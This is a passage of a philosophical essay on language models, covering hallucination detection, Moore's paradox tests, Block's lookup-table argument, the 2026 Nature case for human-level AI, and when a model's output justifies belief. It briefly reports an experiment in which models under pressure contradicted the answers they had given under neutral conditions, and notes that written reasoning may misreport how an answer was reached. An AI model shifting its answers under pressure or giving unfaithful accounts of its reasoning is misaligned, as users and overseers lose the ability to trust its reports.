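Another problem is the amount of computation, since a hundred answers require 4,950 pairwise comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with much less computation, while *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to estimate it from the model's internal activity. For long answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. It draws 25 answers and counts how many support the claim, contradict it or do neither. An assistant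 could use such a figure to choose between "Canberra" and "probably Canberra", so that its wording better matches the evidence.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A speaker can more easily word an answer to fit the evidence if she understands what an unqualified statement commits her to. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The oddness disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud.

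Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this to test whether models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it out. They wrote Moore-style sentences about 200 simple facts, such as whether a gate is closed, and asked 11 open models of various sizes and Claude Haiku 5.5 whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't generally make them more acceptable, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

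The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin reads it and adds, "but I don't believe that." The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than as a sincere statement.

| Sentence | With written reasoning | Without |
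|---|---|---|
| Moore-style, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Moore-style, with nothing read ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |
| Ordinary | +6 | +15 |

The classroom mostly rescued only the sentence that Robin was reading, so the models responded to what she was doing with the words.

To find out how the models reached these judgements, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each. In a separate task, the model had to infer Robin's situation from her words. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which she would have said those words. In one situation, Robin has engineers' evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would call the walkway unsafe and would not say "It is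 safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when given that sentence, many of the same models accepted this as a situation in which she could have said it.

Written reasoning made such mismatches more common. Without it, they occurred in 2% to 34% of the cases where they were possible, and with it, in 27% to 58%, depending on the model family. In the tests of wording and situation, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and applied a known rule instead of working out what Robin would say.

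The mismatch is good evidence that the answers in the two tasks did not come from one consistent picture of the speaker. It is weaker evidence for the recalled rule because, as the researchers accept, written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. People might also be inconsistent if they had to rate all 12 situations in both directions, and larger commercial models may do better.

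A speaker also needs to keep belief and knowledge apart, since people can believe falsehoods but can't know them. *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, a 2025 paper by Mirac Suzgun and co-authors, reports that the models it tested could not do this reliably. Those models are no longer the leading ones, but the distinction is easy to get wrong in ordinary conversation. For example, a user might write that she believes Sydney is Australia's capital. If she then asks what she believes the capital is, the correct answer is Sydney, but if she asks whether she knows that it is Sydney, the correct answer is no, because the capital is Canberra.

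## Is good performance evidence of intelligence?

Zheng and colleagues' models often judged "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" correctly, perhaps by recalling a famous rule about such sentences. Teachers set questions that pupils haven't seen because pupils can memorise answers. Language models now do well on many unseen questions, including some that nobody had answered before. Whether this makes them intelligent depends on what else could produce such results, and on whether "intelligent" describes results at all.

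### Turing's game and Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions in typed messages. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

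In the best-known version of the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of their field's goal, which was to build a machine whose behaviour we would call intelligent in a human, and that they never thought of holding such contests.

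Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a March 2025 contest in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. Since a machine can't be more human than a person, the judges presumably relied on how they expected people to sound.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that human judges are a poor test of intelligence. Some would reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style, and others are easily fooled. The chat program ELIZA had only about two hundred lines of code, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore offered Turing's supporters a better definition that doesn't rely on judges. It defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

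He then described a machine that meets this definition. A large team lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

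Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones will beat one of them or draw with both, even if he is no good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require the process to be like ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He also says that if people built a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine and not to its builders. So his argument gives us a reason to look inside a language model, but no reason to expect that we will find no intelligence there.

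### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁷⁰ would remain. Block describes a smaller version that stores a single reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities. If the interrogator supplies half the words, there are still about 10²³⁵. Block's own rough figure for an hour of conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters is far too small to store such a table, so it isn't looking up its replies in one.

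The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that the table is a counterexample to any definition of intelligence by behaviour, because it behaves well but isn't intelligent. A definition has to hold in every possible case, including ones that would need more matter than exists. Block agrees, and he anticipates an obvious repair, which is to define intelligence as giving sensible replies without such an explosive search. That adds a condition on how the machine works, and Block's argument is that a definition of intelligence needs one.

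They are right about definitions. But people who point to a model's performance are usually offering evidence of intelligence, and for evidence the size of Block's table matters a lot. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in the room even though a forger could have planted it, and its strength depends on how likely forgery was. Block's table is too large for any real system to be one, so it isn't a rival explanation of anything a real system does.

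Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which we don't know.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published the best-known case for inferring intelligence from performance, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, answer yes. They point out that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they do and say, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides the matter, but the evidence builds up. This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. They want us to judge machines the same way.

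They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in each. A calculator, for example, has depth without breadth. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. They also don't require a human way of thinking, because that would assume from the start that only humanlike thinking counts as intelligence.

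Johnson describes Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test requires. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that models had already reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

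Much of their article answers objections. They argue that the models aren't parrots, because a parrot should fail on new problems and the models don't. They complain that whenever models succeed at a task, sceptics predict failure on a slightly harder one. They also reject the charge that the models lack a model of the world, arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. This is a weak requirement. The man in Searle's room could also give correct answers to such questions, and the philosopher Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that the article doesn't address this thought experiment. Experiments that look for inner models, such as those with Othello, are better evidence than a definition that doesn't require inner models.

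They answer the objection about bodies by saying that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and ran his own life. Conner thinks the serious worry is about feedback, because a generally intelligent system has to notice how its surroundings respond and adapt its behavior. That worry applies less to an agent that runs its code and reads the error message than to a chatbot that only talks.

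On agency, Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers correctly but only when asked. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replies that someone has to decide what is worth doing in an unfamiliar situation, and that if the user always decides, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another reader answers that companies choose to sell models without goals of their own because such goals would be dangerous, and that researchers have built agents that set their own goals.

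The first reader is right that an oracle lacks a real ability, that of choosing problems. But a mathematician who worked only on problems that colleagues suggested would still be intelligent. It seems that choosing problems is one part of intelligence, and that a system can be poor at it and good at the rest.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models hallucinate by noting that people also have false memories and often state them with confidence. This shows that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, but not that people and models fail in the same way. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is limited, which many models still do badly.

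### Why the machine's origin matters

Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour mainly because we know where the behaviour came from. Normally we can tell at a quick look that an apple in a shop grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that the apple might be one of theirs, a quick look would no longer be enough. In the same way, he thinks, we may infer intelligence from a person's conversation but not from the same conversation with a machine. This isn't prejudice, because we are using everything we know.

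Some invented numbers show how far this goes. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if real ÷ chance of the evidence if fake)

Suppose one apple in 10,000 at the grocer's is fake, while half the apples in a film company's store are. If the fakes look exactly like real apples, looking at an apple doesn't change the odds that it's real, which stay at 9,999 to 1 at the grocer's and 1 to 1 in the store. But if real apples always taste of apple and only one fake in a thousand does, then the odds that an apple from the store is real rise to 1,000 to 1 once we bite it and it tastes of apple.

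So a suspicious origin makes weak evidence worthless, but strong evidence can overcome it. Fluent conversation is weak evidence, because training on human writing would produce it whether or not the system was intelligent. Strong evidence would be success at a task that a mere imitator of human writing would probably fail. Maudlin could still say that passing shows only success, because he thinks intelligence means doing a task in a way suitably similar to ours. But he would then have to say which similarities count. He allows that a silicon-based alien could count as intelligent if it had evolved somewhat as we did.

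Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, which already explains the models' output. On this view, to show that a machine is intelligent, we would need behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

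No machine could pass that test, because a computer's mechanism fully accounts for whatever it does, however clever. But an explanation by mechanism and one by mental states can both be true, as with the woman who reaches for a glass. Vannacci can reply that people are a special case, because we got the concept of intelligence from humans. That reply exempts people from the test, but machines would still have to meet a condition that has nothing to do with how well or in what way they think.

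Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint about circularity in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers optimise models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so we can't use those signs to show that the models think. This is a good objection to the Turing test, but it is weaker for tasks where looking right isn't enough. Salvaggio partly concedes this, remarking that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

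Other critics object to the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they take humans as the standard but later call it anthropocentric to require control of a body. *Turing cycles*, a post on a philosophy blog, doubts that there is a single thing to define. It treats human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of related abilities, so that the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

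### Proofs, calculations and an easy exam

When the *Nature* article came out, readers could reasonably doubt that models had done anything very original. A reader of Leiter Reports quoted a new paper on AI solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its authors suspected that people had found many of the solutions years earlier and not bothered to publish them, and thought that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems.

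Results later in 2026 made that doubt outdated. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November.

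Credit for the first result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. As with Block's pun, if a person supplied the main idea, that person deserves the credit for it, though the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof.

A reliable checker can't explain this success by itself, as a sceptic might suggest. Even a program that guessed at random would succeed eventually if a checker rejected its bad guesses, but there are far too many possible guesses for this to work, just as there are too many possible conversations for Block's table. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of just 100 tokens, and serious proofs are much longer. Something must therefore make the model's attempts good enough to be worth checking.

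*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which leaves less room for argument about whether the model had already seen the answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes, which is hard to explain if the model was only reproducing what people write. However, the problems were well defined, so the test didn't measure whether the model could decide which calculations are worth doing.

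Models are less impressive on some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 such questions, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when each had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the question.

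What we can conclude from that drop depends on whether the models fail the same questions every time. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the others, its score would stay at 97% however often we asked. If instead it had an independent 3% chance of failing on each try, it would get five out of five right with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. This is only a comparison, because the real test included variants, which may have been harder, but it suggests that many of the errors were on questions the models could usually answer. Such errors are a problem for a user who needs the right answer every time, but they are much weaker evidence that the models lack the ability.

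### What failures show

Grzankowski and colleagues examine a common argument from uneven performance. According to this argument, a model with some ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Her tutor should start to wonder whether he has been reusing questions.

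They accept this kind of reasoning but think people apply it too quickly. Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge a person has, from performance, what she manages to do with it on a given day. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly hasn't forgotten how to add. When models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive tokens and not letters, the mistake comes more from how they receive the word than from an inability to count.

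People could use the distinction to excuse any failure, so it needs a test. If we blame a failure on something other than the model's ability, the model should succeed once we remove that obstacle. Spelling the word out letter by letter is one such test. A defender who can't name the obstacle, or who finds that removing it makes no difference, should give up the excuse.

People also fail in strange and regular ways. If we read them a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many will later insist that "sleep" was on it when it wasn't. They also say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with how some models answer changed versions of an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The surgeon is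 his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the mother was the one who died, or when the story stressed that the surgeon was a man. They seem to have matched the question to a familiar answer, as people do with the Moses question.

The comparison shows that one such mistake doesn't prove an inability to reason, though the mistakes aren't necessarily equal. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less vulnerable to this particular trap. An agent that makes mistakes its employer would never anticipate is also harder to supervise.

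How much a failure counts also depends on how finely we define the ability. Suppose a model solves equations for x but fails when a picture of an apple stands for the unknown. The failure counts against the model if the ability is algebra, but not if it is algebra in the usual notation. An inflationist can define the ability so narrowly that only the successes count, and a deflationist can make the definition so demanding that most people fail too. The same difficulty arises when we demand that models be tested on new questions. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not make it new, but people also do better on puzzles that look like ones they know, so we can't require complete novelty only when testing models.

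An example from Leiter Reports shows why the cause of a failure matters. One reader cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew good possums but put the labels almost anywhere, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The reader blamed the models' lack of experience of the world. Another reader suspected an engineering fault, since developers had often trained the parts that handle images separately and attached them afterwards. *Humanity's First Exam* found that problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with these problems than with text. That fits the second reader's suspicion, but a model that can't see where an ear is may still lack something more than good engineering.

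The other case comes from the philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog. He reports that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so training a model on the opinions doesn't expose it to those reasons. Leiter concludes that models are less intelligent than people who understand the courts. A reader objected that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The reader seems right, since a brilliant foreigner who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes.

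### Potemkin understanding

We trust exams because we know how people misunderstand things. Someone who can explain what a haiku is can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher who has heard the explanation needn't test that too. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a correct explanation is good evidence of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model may explain a concept correctly without understanding it. The title refers to the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

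In one example, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem that followed the scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. The models correctly defined concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases about 94% of the time, but often failed to apply the same concepts.

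Newer models have replaced those and may do better, but the point about exams doesn't depend on the scores. Passing the bar exam is good evidence that a person can do much of what lawyers do, because we know what people who pass can usually do. A model's pass is good evidence that it can answer bar exam questions, but we have to test its other legal abilities separately. The argument also doesn't show that the models understood nothing. People, too, can have the ability to explain a concept or to use it without having both, though usually it's the explanation they can't give. Many native speakers, for example, use the subjunctive correctly but couldn't define it.

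### Reasoning by imitation

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a good imitation of reasoning can be real reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning imitates a person thinking aloud. It tries one approach, detects an error in what it has written, and tries another. They point out that children also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and that adults use methods whose principles they have never understood. They conclude that some reasoning is simply a kind of behaviour, and that understanding is useful for it but not necessary.

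They think "stochastic parrot" fairly described earlier models but should now be dropped, because parrots don't learn anything from their own utterances. They also worry that the phrase leads people to underestimate what current models can do, including the harm they can cause. But they consider the models' reasoning brittle, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a model without common sense may not detect the error.

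Imitation isn't always enough, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated addition gives a real total. Reasoning seems more like addition, at least when the steps help produce the answer. If a model uses its written steps to reach an answer and would have failed without them, it is hard to see what the reasoning lacks as reasoning, whatever the model itself may lack. Block's machine could also print a page of steps before its answer, but they wouldn't affect the answer, which was already on the tape. Because the condition concerns how the answer is produced, Kempt and Lavie's view is less purely behavioural than they make it sound.

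Models have found proofs that a checker accepted, and those proofs are strictly valid deductions. This contradicts the critics' further claim that models can't produce such deductions because they work with probabilities.

### Doing well and working well

If "intelligent" describes what a system achieves, the evidence from 2026 shows that models are intelligent in much of mathematics and in well-defined physics calculations. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. By the same standard, the best models are still uneven, and they are weaker at visual tasks than at calculation.

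Not everyone accepts that such successes show a general ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that machines can never have general intelligence, because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that produce it. This claim is about what machines will never do, so it is compatible with anything they have done so far. It would be more informative if it named a task that no machine will ever manage.

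If "intelligent" describes how a system works, good performance is weaker evidence of intelligence. It rules out the simplest mechanisms, such as a table of stored replies or a blind search, because they couldn't have produced these results. But it doesn't show that a model works as we do, and Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 shows that it may not. A reader of Leiter Reports compares the *Nature* argument to firing a shell from a huge cannon, measuring its speed and range against a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy is unfair to a system that can change course when a test fails, but it correctly implies that results alone don't show how a system achieved them.

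Block thought his machine lacked a certain richness in how it handled information, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems. He admitted he couldn't say much more about it. A system that finds new proofs in a space far too large to search blindly very probably has some of that richness, at least for mathematics. We would have to vary the problems and look inside the network to find out which principles it uses, and whether it uses the same ones when it gives advice about a divorce.

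## When a model's word is a reason to believe something

Suppose a woman asks a model about her divorce, and the answer is that she has 28 days to reply to a court document. She can't look inside the network, but she has the answer, perhaps some written reasoning, and whatever she knows about how often such answers are right. Whether this gives her a reason to believe the answer depends partly on what kind of source she takes the model to be.

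### Witnesses and instruments

If a friend tells us that Jimmy Carter was the 39th president of the United States, we take his word for it. If a thermometer reads 26 °C, we believe it because similar thermometers have been reliable. Philosophers call the first belief testimony-based and the second instrument-based. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) uses both examples and notes that a chatbot resembles both the friend and the thermometer, since it is a machine that answers in sentences.

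These two kinds of reliance go wrong in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A lawyer who gives a client the wrong deadline because he didn't bother to look it up arguably betrays the client, whereas an alarm clock that breaks doesn't betray its owner.

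Most philosophers of testimony deny that machines can testify. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds three assumptions behind this denial: a testifier must have intentions, be responsible for what she says, and be someone we can trust in Baier's sense. But Freiman thinks theories of instruments suit chatbots badly, because they explain when to believe a gauge and not how to assess a sentence, so she proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Iizuka replies that this category is only a sketch so far, because it doesn't tell us when such beliefs are justified.

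On Ernest Sosa's account, an instrument's reading is a reason to believe something only if the instrument is actually reliable in the situation and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as repeated good results or another person's recommendation. These conditions seem to work for sentences too. We can count how many of a model's statements about court deadlines are true, much as we can compare a thermometer with a standard. Mallory (2025), in *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, puts models in the same class as instruments.

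Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a stricter view in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. They argue that machines can't take responsibility, so a machine's output gives us no reason to believe anything until a person vouches for it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but only as we would from the reading on a measuring instrument. If a doctor relies on faulty software and then defends herself by citing its output, she is offering an excuse rather than a justification.

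This view is less strict in practice than it sounds. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone can vouch for a machine even if she can't explain how it works, provided she has found it reliable over time and her peers respect her judgement. The machine's track record is then most of the reason to believe it, and the person vouching for it is there to answer for it if it fails.

A model's track record can be strong evidence that its answers are right. If a model answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds only for questions like the ones in the test, so a perfect record on capital cities is poor evidence that the model will be right about court deadlines.

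### What each of the four views permits

People who think a model's output has no meaning can accept all of this. We rely on thermometers, though the height of the mercury doesn't assert anything. Iizuka points out that we always interpret instruments, as when we see a clock showing 1:55:06 and conclude that it's about five to two. A sceptic about meaning can interpret a model's sentences in the same way and rely on them if such interpretations have usually turned out true, but she can't call the model honest.

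People who think models write without regard for truth can also rely on a model's track record, but they have reason to apply it only to similar questions. If a model gets deadlines right because training rewarded answers that people could check, it may not be as reliable on questions whose answers nobody could check.

Inflationists can go further and treat some output as testimony, which lets them ask whether the model is honest as well as whether it is accurate. They still need the track record, because an honest source can be wrong, as the technician was who read the wrong row of the printout. According to Iizuka, Billy Wheeler thinks a machine can testify if it can deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Iizuka doubted in 2024 that chatbots had this ability. That doubt is harder to sustain after the experiment by Ren and colleagues, in which models under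 pressure contradicted the answers they had given under neutral conditions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* offers a more cautious option, which is to use testimony as a model for thinking about AI systems without claiming that they literally testify.

The fourth view, that the words aren't the model's own, has two versions. In one, the words belong to a character the model plays. The track record then belongs to that character too, so tests of the Assistant don't show how reliable the same network is when it plays Aristotle. In the other, the words belong to the people who wrote the training text. The model is then more like a library, and it makes sense to ask for the source. A working link lets the user trace the model's answer to a person or institution that vouched for the claim.

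### Old corrections and new ones

A track record describes past performance, so a user needs some reason to expect that performance to continue. Reynolds looks for that reason in how facts can affect a system's output. An output is "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can change what the system produces, accepts or withdraws.

Some of this influence comes from the people who corrected the training text. The rest reaches the system while it is in use, through a search, a measurement or a program that it runs.

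Reynolds contrasts a citation with a piece of code. Suppose someone asks a model without search for an article on theories of truth. It produces an author, a journal and a year that resemble other references in the field. The article may exist, but if it doesn't, nothing in the process will reveal the mistake. Now suppose a model with tools writes a function for leap years that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. It runs the function on a set of tests, and the test for 1900 fails. The error message becomes part of its text, and the model adds the rule about centuries and runs the tests again. The model may have relied as much on resemblance to other programs for its first draft as it did on resemblance to other references for the citation, but running the tests gave it evidence of the mistake in the function.

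For a live route to correct errors, Reynolds requires five things:

- The relevant fact can reach the system.
- The system can detect a mismatch with it.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
- The result is specific enough to guide a response.
- The response improves the output in time.

If a thermometer has a separate monitor that raises correct alarms but people ignore them all, it meets the first four conditions and its errors still go uncorrected. A search engine that returns last year's court rules fails the first condition, although its answer will look well researched.

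Inherited correction has limits too. A model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of many corrections, but people made those corrections to fit the party line. Training against a proof checker or a set of tests avoids that problem, but it still can't give the finished model information about later events.

Reynolds offers this explanation as an alternative to the charge of bullshit. If the problem is that facts have no way into the process, the remedy is "a route, not a better attitude". This explanation also avoids the question of whether a model can care about anything.

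The account predicts that each addition to a model will help only with the tasks that need it.

| Addition | Should help with | Should help little with |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Recent or well-documented facts | Measurements that nobody has recorded |
| Running code | Calculations and programs | Requirements that the tests leave out |
| Images | Recognising objects | Precise measurement |
| Human ratings | Tone and fit with the conversation | Facts the raters can't check |
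| Repeated sampling | Consistency | Mistakes the model makes every time |

Reynolds proposes a medical experiment to test this. Some questions would ask what published guidelines recommend, and others would depend on a current measurement of a particular patient. Search should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool should mainly help with the patient questions. If search alone helped about equally with both, that would count against the account.

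However, a simpler theory, that systems do better when they have more relevant information, makes the same prediction. Reynolds accepts this and proposes a harder test, in which researchers would fix the details of both theories in advance and see which better predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks. If the simpler theory did as well, there would be no reason to prefer the more complicated one. Reynolds has so far tried the analysis only on simulated data, so the predictions are plausible but untested.

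### Asking twice

The woman with the court document might ask the model again and feel reassured when it gives the same answer. How much that should reassure her depends on whether the second answer could have been wrong in a different way.

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. Two independent sources like this are both right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they agree, the chance that they are right is

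0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 98.8%

Now suppose both answers come from one model, and that when the first is wrong, the second repeats the error 80% of the time. Both are then wrong in 8% of cases (0.1 × 0.8). The second answer is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so in another 2% of cases it is wrong when the first was right. That leaves 88% in which both are right, and the chance that two agreeing answers are right is

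0.88 / (0.88 + 0.08) ≈ 91.7%

A single answer already had a 90% chance of being right, so the repetition has added less than two percentage points. If the model always repeated its errors, the repetition would add nothing. Two answers from one model also agree more often than the independent sources do (96% of the time versus 82%), even though their agreement is weaker evidence.

Disagreement between the two answers is much more informative than agreement. If they differ, at least one must be wrong, and in this example the chance that the first is right drops from 90% to 50%. Methods that measure the spread of repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, are therefore better at showing that an answer may be wrong than at confirming that it is right.

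Human witnesses can have the same problem. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives an example in which Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on what Eve told them. We can discover this by questioning Carol and Bob. The post argues that with text from a model, there is nobody to cross-examine and nobody's reputation is at stake. A user can ask the model follow-up questions, but without a search the replies draw on the same training as the first answer.

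A second model from another company is a better check only if it makes different mistakes, and two models trained on much the same websites may make many of the same ones. Reynolds suggests measuring how often a checker repeats the errors of the system it checks, instead of assuming that models from different companies make independent errors. For a filing deadline, the court's own website is a better second source than any number of additional model answers.

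### Leaning on truths that fit together

Some people hope that models can detect many errors without outside help, because falsehoods don't fit with everything else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies are disconnected. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, asks how far a model can rely on these connections.

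Queloz calls truths consistent if they don't contradict one another, and coherent if they also support one another, so that we can infer some from others. Nicholas Rescher illustrates coherence with a noughts-and-crosses grid whose only x is in the left-hand square of the middle row. If we delete "the x is not in the third column" from a list of truths about the grid, we can recover it as long as the list still includes the truths that there is one x, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. A model could in principle fill gaps in its training text in the same way.

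It could also correct mistakes. Queloz compares this to a detective who questions several witnesses who have agreed on a false story. The story may be consistent, but it will probably contradict something the detective has established independently, and then the detective can reconsider everything those witnesses said. Without such a fact to check against, a model might build more falsehoods on its first mistake and end up with a story that is consistent but false.

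In practice, Queloz thinks, current models probably benefit from this only to a limited extent, because their training rewards consistency and coherence only indirectly. There is also a limit in principle. Value pluralists hold that truths about values don't necessarily form a coherent whole. In a divorce, what is best for the children may conflict with what is fair to one of the parents, and there may be no further truth that settles the question. Queloz concludes that the less a model can rely on truths fitting together, the less we can leave such decisions to it. Replying to a critic in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz cites Muriel Leuenberger's argument that the personal nature of these decisions counts against even AI advisers tailored to one person.

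Plain facts can be isolated too. Nothing else we know about a stranger implies that her birthday is 3 March. The deadline in the court document is only partly isolated, because legal rules are connected in many ways, but 30 days would fit with most of them as well as 28. Coherence is most useful in subjects like geography and arithmetic, where a wrong answer soon conflicts with other answers.

### Reading the reasoning

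Many models write out their reasoning, and a user might trust an answer more if the steps look sound. She can treat the steps as an argument and check each one, in which case it doesn't matter how the model actually reached its answer. Or she can treat them as a report of what led to the answer, which is useful only if the report is accurate, or "faithful".

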